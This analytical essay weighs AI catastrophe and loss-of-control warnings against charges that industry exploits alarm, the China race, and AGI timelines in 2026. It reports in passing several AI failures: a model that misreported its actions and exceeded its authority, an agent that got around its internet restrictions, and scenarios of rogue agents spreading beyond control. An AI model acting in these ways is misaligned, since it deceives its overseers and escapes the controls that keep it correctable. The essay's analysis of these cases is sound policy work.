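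RAND researchers have disagreed about which outcome matters most. On a panel covered in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two of them, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra, did not consider AI an irreversible threat at present. Kalra pointed to humanity's resilience over millions of years, though that record is less reassuring about new dangers than about familiar ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review, *Extinction of the human species*, finds that any cause of extinction would have to be either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented. Two other panelists, Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott, saw a threat to humanity's future and stressed that it could take forms other than extinction. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Boudreaux describes a slow-moving catastrophe in which people gradually lose the institutions and the power to act that make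 life meaningful. Alstott says one risk that keeps him up at night is the return of smallpox, made by people who previously could not have done so.

A defense planner would put Alstott's concern first. A disease that killed 1 percent of the world's population, or 82 million people, could disable armies and governments without coming close to causing extinction. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of Americans would still leave about 34,000 alive, but there would no longer be a United States to defend. The difference between a few survivors and none matters enormously to anyone who cares about future generations, but it would change a defense plan very little.

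RAND's (2024) catastrophic risk assessment for the US government covers AI along with asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It examines the likelihood and consequences of each where possible, and whether the risk will change in the next decade. An assessment with that horizon can cover a pandemic or a broken command system, but not what an AI might do over millions of years.

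Loss of control is harder to classify, because planners have to respond before they know whether it is permanent. In one of the "Day After AGI" exercises, which Predd and colleagues ran four times, participants had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three emergency measures against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools to fight it. He was considering a threat to human well-being or the continuity of government, which is a much lower threshold than extinction. Officials share the concern. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reports on a survey about losing control of AI in which nearly half the respondents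 had worked or still worked for the Defense Department.

| Outcome | What would remain | What a planner can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Survivors who can govern themselves and rebuild | Monitor diseases, protect infrastructure, prepare for recovery |
| Permanent loss of control | People who cannot overrule the AI | Keep AI out of launch decisions, limit its access to critical systems, prepare ways to shut it down |
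| Extinction | Nobody | Prevent the other two outcomes, and help isolated communities survive |

Many of these measures overlap, so a government can begin them without deciding how likely extinction is. In March, RAND (2026) proposed making resilience the central goal of AI policy, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Resilience is a good response to mass death because survivors can rebuild. It is much less useful once an AI has permanently taken control, because people would no longer be free to carry out the recovery.

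## The charge that industry profits from alarm

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from companies that sell it, which leads some skeptics to ask who gains when people believe the warnings.

Jon Lindsay, who argues that automated warfare will need more human judgment, has told security analysts that any discussion of AGI must begin with the strong incentives to overhype advanced technology. AI companies need enormous sums for data centers, and he thinks visions of paradise and of apocalypse both help sell their products and policies. Defense contractors and the government offices that buy weapons also gain, because a possible Chinese or Russian victory in the race to superintelligence justifies expensive AI weapons. Lindsay calls much of this talk "bullshit," which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech meant to persuade without regard for whether it is true. That differs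 from lying, since an executive might half believe a forecast and repeat it because it works.

Lindsay compares AGI to cyberwar. He says people with a stake in the subject exaggerated the threat of catastrophic attacks, while espionage was the more common problem. *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022) argues that cyber security firms have a similar incentive, because talk of permanent emergency helps the industry keep its influence. But the comparison does not justify dismissing every warning. Lindsay also says the espionage was real and widespread, so people who discounted everything the industry said would have missed it.

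He calls this kind of exaggeration securitization. Political scientists use the word more broadly, to describe how political actors persuade others that something is an existential threat and requires extraordinary measures. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) traces this meaning to a 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that the attempt succeeds only if an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim. Claims about abstract threats meet less resistance because people have no direct experience to check them against.

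In this broader sense, securitization can involve a real threat as well as an invented one. The race with China is a successful example because it led Washington to restrict chip exports. The extinction warning has been less successful, since it has not persuaded Trump.

The charge against industry has three versions: that hype helps companies raise money, that safety rules keep out their smaller rivals, and that talk of a race with China helps them win contracts and get looser rules. The evidence for each is different.

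### Raising money

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into the computing power that a few large companies already control. It points out that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, agrees that investment depends heavily on this promise. He advises policymakers to be doubly suspicious when companies put AGI at the center of a policy proposal.

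Individuals can profit too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centers. These investments give him a reason to promote his forecast of AGI by 2027, but someone who sincerely believed that forecast would probably buy the same shares.

The claim that fear raises money is harder to prove. The AI Now Institute says that warnings of extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful and so encourage people to adopt them. The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings does look bad. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within one fortnight both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for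 civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation while its chief executive called for a slower pace.

These events show that alarm and fundraising can occur together, but not that alarm helps companies raise money. Alarm may even hurt sales. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down worried some of their customers, and that the effect on their share offerings was unclear.

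### Keeping out rivals

Lindsay also notes that the companies that stand to benefit from AGI are asking for safety regulation, which would make it harder for new firms to compete. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes one way this happens in AI: officials know they lack expertise, so they seek it from the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

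The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who thinks the leading companies are building a "moat" and using safety as the reason. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that tests AI models. He notes that the companies are not asking for more oversight from CAISI and instead want to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for an evaluation lab, so he has a stake, but readers can easily check his point against the companies' proposals.

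There is also evidence against this version. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes centralized regulation of AI, says that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new ones. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The requirement would have applied mainly to companies rich enough to train those models, yet the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing it. In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates. Much of the industry's money has therefore gone into preventing regulation. The moat theory is more convincing when a company asks for weak rules that it would help write.

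Some people who fear AI also distrust AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* who believes the danger is real, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of safety was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political pressure for real action.

### Selling the race with China

The evidence is strongest for the third version. Transformer's article, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, draws on a research paper she wrote with several co-authors. It describes how companies have used the race with China to ask for money and lighter regulation:

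- In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- In January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". His company had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
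- In 2025, OpenAI's comments on the White House AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. OpenAI cited the competition as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data.

According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favor regulation change their position when he brings up China. In the same article, the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, says that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Hashim co-wrote the research paper, so his statement is not independent support for its findings.

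All this is good evidence that companies use the story to get what they want. It is weaker evidence that the story won them the contracts, because the Pentagon might have bought the same products anyway. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics who say the story serves technology firms and defense contractors. They also found that officials and policy commentators promote it because they consider AI's military uses vital to national security, so companies may have exploited a fear that the government already had.

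Companies also draw different conclusions from the race with China. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that selling advanced chips to China means "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD agrees that the best chips need export controls but wants American technology to spread around the world. Each position suits the speaker's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and AMD sells chips.

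The charge can become impossible to disprove. If critics say that a company that wants regulation is trying to keep out competitors, and that one that opposes regulation is trying to escape control, then nothing a company says about regulation could count in its favor. Lindsay criticizes AGI stories for containing contradictions from which any conclusion follows, and a careless version of his own argument would have the same fault. Critics can avoid this by naming a company, the policy it wants and what it would gain.

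### The skeptics' funders, and everyone else's

Think tanks deserve the same suspicion. The donors to the RAND program behind the collection by Kreps and colleagues include Open Philanthropy, Longview, Jaan Tallinn, Good Ventures and Founders Pledge. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

The collection gives some support to RAND's claim that donors do not influence its findings. It includes Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence, which a donor who wanted to spread alarm would be unlikely to choose. But donors can influence research without changing any conclusion, because they help decide which subjects get studied. A well-funded program on AGI makes AGI look more important than subjects that nobody funds.

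Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its article nevertheless names two of the foundation's grantees, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race. The account is somewhat more credible because it reflects poorly on organizations that Transformer's funder supports.

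People who dismiss the danger also have interests, so ignoring everyone with a stake would leave few people to listen to. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down, has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which warns that state AI laws will help China. Jensen Huang, who says there has been too much alarm, would lose chip sales in a slowdown. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety message as a way to strengthen its market position, but Anthropic wants to restrict chip sales to China, which may give a Chinese university its own reasons to criticize the company.

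### What a motive can show

A company's financial motive for saying that AGI is near makes the claim weaker evidence, but does not make it false. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that AGI will arrive soon at 20 percent before hearing from a company. The analyst thinks the company would say "AGI soon" 90 percent of the time if AGI were near, and 70 percent of the time if it were not, because the claim attracts investors. Hearing the claim should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 24 percent.

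In 1,000 such cases, AGI would really be near in 200, and the company would say so in 180 of them. It would also say so in 560 of the other 800. The claim would therefore be true in 180 of 740 cases, or about 24 percent. The general formula is:

Updated chance = (prior × *a*) / (prior × *a* + (1 − prior) × *b*)

Here the prior is the chance before the new evidence, *a* is how often the company would act this way if AGI were near, and *b* is how often it would if AGI were not near.

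| What the company does | If AGI is near | If AGI is not near | Updated chance, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says AGI is coming soon | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Does not say so | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Takes a costly step | 50% | 10% | 56% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters how likely a company would be to do the same thing if AGI were not near. A claim that helps the company barely changes the estimate, because the company would probably make it anyway. If the company stays silent, the estimate falls a good deal, because it had a reason to speak. A step that hurts the company raises the estimate much more than a helpful claim does, even though a company might well not take that step when AGI is near.

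Hearing the claim from more companies adds less evidence than it seems to, because they compete for similar investors and have similar reasons to make it. If the analyst treated "AGI soon" statements from five companies as independent, the estimate would rise to about 47 percent, but the fifth statement adds very little to the first.

### Were the pauses of 2026 costly?

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or financial loss if it fails to keep its word. Some losses come at the start, some come later, and some can be recovered over time. A public promise counts if breaking it would embarrass the sender.

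Several actions in 2026 might qualify. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release, giving only selected partners access so they could strengthen their defenses, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. In September, Altman delayed OpenAI's share offering until 2027, citing safety, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to exceed its authority.

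A skeptic can explain each of these actions without assuming that AGI is near. Limiting access to Mythos also advertised how powerful it was. The Associated Press described the stock market as jittery, which is an ordinary reason to delay a share offering. OpenAI paused training after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and any company might stop work after such a failure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep Astra's underlying model and train it further, so it can recover part of the cost. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

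If these pressures meant that OpenAI would have shelved a model 40 percent of the time even with AGI far away, instead of 10 percent, the estimate would rise from 20 percent to only about 24 percent, the same as after the easily made statement.

Even if the skeptic is right, OpenAI accepted a commercial disadvantage. It gave up a product launch just before its annual developer conference, and Anthropic released a new model the same day. Publicly admitting that a model deceives its users is also unlikely to attract customers. The decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes some safety problems seriously. But a company would want to fix a dishonest product whether AGI was two years away or thirty, so the decision is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive and even weaker evidence about extinction.

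The people building AI may also be sincere and wrong. Jacob Coxon says they "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about them, the accusation of cynicism is unfair. But Salvaggio points out that people who doubt AGI is possible or desirable rarely choose to work on it, so the strong belief inside the companies comes partly from who joins them.

A company could give stronger evidence of its sincerity by accepting an auditor that it had not chosen and that had the power to stop a release. Amodei and Altman have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but Stosz says it is still unclear what access the evaluators would have and whether they could remain independent.

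## The charge that safety advocacy helps China

Some skeptics worry more about the effects of AI warnings than about the motives behind them. They fear that an alarmed United States will slow its own companies while China carries on. In September 2026, the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House all argued against a slowdown, saying the United States needed to stay ahead.

### The hawks' case

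Nobody knows whether or when people will lose control of AI, but hawks think American delay would probably give China the lead, and with it put the most powerful technology in the hands of a one-party state. In an essay against safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

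Some people who fear AI accept part of this charge. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he added, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

An American law restricting AI development would slow American companies, and a treaty would slow only the governments that kept to it. SC Media reports that cybersecurity professionals raised this objection in September 2026, saying a pause would require Russia and China to take part.

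Compliance with an AI agreement would also be hard to check. The 1963 test ban treaty, as The New Indian Express points out, covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

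Hawks add that warnings can do harm before any law passes, because frightened voters may block data centers and research. On September 14, President Trump wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and added that only China was happy about it. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that many voters oppose new data centers. But it also describes worries about jobs and education, and data centers use a lot of electricity, so the opposition may have little to do with warnings of extinction.

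A person can accept all this, think AI very dangerous and still prefer that Americans build it first.

### From the Action Plan to the quarrel of September 2026

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026). The AI Action Plan followed in July, with more than 90 measures. David Sacks, who coordinated it, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Common Dreams (2026). In a November 2025 executive order, Trump compared the task to the Manhattan Project.

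Anthropic's Mythos model disrupted this policy in spring 2026. Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes Vance as alarmed on a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. The administration considered a formal government review of new models, but Trump disliked parts of the plan and the White House made the review voluntary, according to Alberto. Anthropic also had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. The administration, which opposed safety rules, therefore caused one of the clearest delays to American AI that year.

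On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The next day, Trump answered a reporter's question about a slowdown with "Whoever wins AI wins". On September 14 he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. Vance was more cautious. He acknowledged that AI carries risks and said rules should be smart and careful, as 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026) reports. But in a clip posted by Rupar (2026), he also said it felt "a little bit weird" that companies were begging for regulation, and compared their request to a Trojan horse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

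The administration was less united than these statements suggest. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that most officials wanted to accelerate AI development, but that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about AI improving itself unchecked (*‘It’s going to be fine’: Trump rebuffs rising alarm over AI dangers*). Bessent apparently fears both a Chinese lead and uncontrolled AI.

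On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A hawk can accept the accord more easily than a law because companies could abandon the accord if China caught up. For the same reason, it offers little protection in the situation safety advocates fear most, when competition is fierce and a company that works carefully would lose its lead.

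### What the safety advocates ask for

The best-known appeals of 2026 did not ask for the halt to AI that hawks often argue against. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Its signers want the ability to slow down together, because no company or country can do it alone.

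Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
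3. Democratic governments seek agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

He said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Hawks should welcome that condition. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models from theft, and stop unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him hoping to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability.

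Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two by slowing down is hard to reconcile with his condition that the slowdown use up no more than the American lead. Most estimates put that lead well below a year. To gain a year or two, American companies would need a larger lead, or Chinese developers would have to slow down too.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China leads Americans to overrate its advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. Likewise, despite stories about star researchers returning to China, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. A hawk who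 will not say how large a lead is enough always has a reason to reject restraint, whatever China does.

By late November Amodei also wanted binding rules, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for federal legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, and a regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The hawkish objection applies better to this proposal than to the July letter, because such a law would bind American developers whether or not Beijing agreed to anything.

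### How far behind China is

The size of the lead depends on how one measures it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects several estimates.

| Measure | Chinese lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release dates of comparable models (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | Ignores models that American companies use internally before release |
| The same, adjusted for unreleased models (ChinaTalk) | About 9 months | The two-month adjustment is a personal estimate |
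| Computing power alone (Institute for Progress) | About 13 months | Leaves out what Chinese developers learn from American models |

Other estimates are close to the first two. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations puts the gap at eight months, and Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says it has been about six months for some time. These estimates are averages over many skills. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in agentic coding, which matters most for cyberattacks and for automating AI research.

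The estimate from computing power helps show what a slowdown might cost. The Institute for Progress calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times the AI computing power of Chinese ones. Because 16 is four doublings, a 13-month advantage works out at roughly 3.25 months per doubling:

Lead from computing power, in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American power / Chinese power)

The institute thinks China recovers about 6.5 of those 13 months through distillation, which leaves an actual American lead of 6.5 months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose one doubling of computing power and the lead would shrink to about 3.25 months. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would disappear.

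This is a rough extension of the institute's figures, and it probably overstates the loss. Slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy. ChinaTalk makes the same point about release dates: if copying saves Chinese developers six months and American companies hold back each model for six months longer, Chinese developers start copying six months later, and the gap may barely change. But Chinese developers could still steal a model before its release, and American companies would also have to keep a new model's answers from leaking through their customers.

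Washington has meanwhile tried to widen the lead. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese use of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. The rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Hindustan Times reports that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent has already said it will train its models more slowly. The rule's effect may take time to appear because the biggest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips. The rule also gives China another reason to make its own chips.

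### What restraint has cost so far

Safety work has so far delayed American companies by weeks or a few months. UA.News reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but the United States would lose that much only if every American company waited and no Chinese company did.

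OpenAI soon replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October but was shelved. By early December customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra, which the thezvi newsletter's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost about two months on that product, and perhaps less in underlying capability.

Companies chose these delays, and export controls led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These cases show that modest restraint has not given China the lead. They are weak evidence of how much harm a strict licensing law would do, since such a law might last for years and would be hard to repeal in an emergency. The Los Angeles Times describes a bipartisan bill, the Frontier Act, that would place independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for AI agents. An auditor would take up little of a company's time by watching a training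 run, but could cause a long delay if allowed to stop it.

### Whether Beijing has the same fears

If only China benefits from American alarm, as Trump claims, Chinese officials should welcome proposals for a slowdown, but in public they have done nearly the opposite. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In the same newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that both American camps wanted to contain China. These critics may object mainly to Amodei's export controls, however, and Beijing could dislike those while still welcoming a slowdown in American AI.

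Chinese officials do voice fears about AI, but not always the ones safety advocates have. On September 13 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and he named Mythos as a danger to China's critical infrastructure. His worry was about an American weapon, which gives China a reason to race. President Xi Jinping came closer to the safety advocates' view on November 19, when he told Trump that the two countries should keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Mallaby, who visited Chinese companies and universities in March, found that people there talked about safety more than Washington sometimes assumes.

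On September 25, after a summit at the White House, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

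After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent announced a further agreement, saying that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi spoke of human control over AI in general. Such a promise would be very hard to verify, since outsiders cannot see whether an officer or a program chose a target. During the same visit, Trump said that caution was needed with AI but rejected any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

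Beijing's statements do not prove that it would accept limits on its own developers. But the talks show that an administration that called the danger a hoax in September saw some use in discussing it with China. Chip restrictions did not prevent the talks, since the new rule took effect on the day the two presidents met.

### Safety advocates who want tougher controls

The charge conflicts with what many people concerned about AGI want. Some safety advocates have asked for stricter limits on chip sales to China than President Trump was willing to impose. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models, Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important" than before, in remarks quoted by ChinaTalk. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip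 controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that whoever controls the chips can control AI. Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones were available.

The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a follower each choose whether to pause. The leader can end up pausing while the follower races to catch up. In the model, this outcome goes away when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its chip supply is cut. If the model is right, sharing evidence of AI accidents with Beijing might do more for a joint slowdown than another export rule. But a follower without chips cannot get very far, so controls could still give the two governments time to negotiate.

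### A race without a finish line

Skeptics also disagree about the charge that safety advocacy helps China. A delay of a few months is a disaster only if the first country to reach a certain level of AI gains an advantage that others cannot undo. Trump rejects the warning that AI could destroy humanity but accepts the claim that the winner takes everything. He could be right about both, because a machine might be immensely powerful and still obey its owner. But he would need evidence that people can control such a machine, and the escapes of AI agents in 2026 make that control harder to assume.

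Horowitz and Kahn deny that the race has a finish line. In their view, a country that releases a model six weeks late has lost six weeks of sales and experience, and it can make up the loss by using AI better. Mallaby agrees, saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that "just getting to the frontier first is not the way you win the race". He also suggests that a stronger China might be stabilizing, because the only country to use atomic bombs did so while no other country had them.

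Mallaby is more afraid that a Chinese company will match Mythos within months and release its model with open weights, so that any criminal could download it and run it without safeguards. An American lead would delay such a release but could not prevent it. He would therefore offer China a bargain that a hawk would have to refuse, relaxing some chip controls if China agreed to help keep such models from spreading.

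## How soon could AGI arrive?

A few months' delay hurts a country much more if AGI is close than if it is decades away. In 2024 and 2025, several skeptics gave technical reasons for thinking AGI was far off, and some of their claims were precise enough to compare with later results.

### The technical doubts of 2024 and 2025

Two months after Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027, Kannegieter picked out four "leaps of faith" in the forecast. Aschenbrenner assumed that GPT-4 was about as smart as a bright high-school student, that models could reason, that developers would find enough data, and that they would stop models from hallucinating, or producing false statements that look right. Kannegieter thought that solving these problems would take new methods and more time than Aschenbrenner allowed, though he did not call any of them unsolvable.

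Kannegieter concluded that models matched patterns and had not learned the underlying rules. He relied on questions that a model could not answer from its training data. Models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" completed "B is" with A no more often than with a random name. GPT-4 could do arithmetic with one- or two-digit numbers, but its accuracy never passed 10 percent once the numbers had five digits. On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles without words, the best model scored 43 percent in July 2024, while people averaged 84 percent.

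He cited analysts whose median estimate was that good public text for training AI would run out in 2028. Copyright lawsuits might remove some of it sooner, errors in AI-written text might spoil the rest, and experts had never written down much of what they knew. Hallucination was another problem. An AI that did research would build new work on any results it invented, so being right most of the time would not be enough.

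A year later Horowitz and Kahn listed weaknesses that they thought had persisted in the best models since 2022, including shallow reasoning, poor performance in unfamiliar situations, hallucination, and a lack of long-term memory. They also thought models could not evaluate their own thinking or keep learning after training. The White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan went further after GPT-5's disappointing reception in 2025. He called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved, according to Lovely in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of an MIT Technology Review article. But one weak product in 2025 could not disprove a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2030.

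### What happened to the test scores

Models passed Kannegieter's main test within two years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, has verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The foundation has also made harder versions, the newest of which, ARC-AGI-3, requires the player to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves.

| Test and date | Best AI score | People |
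|---|---|---|
| Original ARC, July 2024 | 43% | 84% on average |
| Original ARC, by July 2026 | 98% | |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 0.5% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, July 2026 | 30.2% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | 62.7%, or 99.9% with extra software | 100% |

The scores for the new test come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026). A preview version of the model that scored 98 percent on the old puzzles got 0.37 percent on the new ones, so skeptics were right that a high score on one test of reasoning can hide a serious weakness. But that weakness did not last, as the best score on the new test rose from almost nothing to 62.7 percent in about six months.

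The two September figures are for the same model, GPT-6 Astra. The higher one comes from a run with OpenAI-designed software that manages what information the model has available as it works. This bears on Horowitz and Kahn's complaint about memory, because the model still seems to need help remembering, but engineers can supply much of that help from outside the model. A test that lasts a few hours cannot show whether a model can learn a job over months, as a new employee does.

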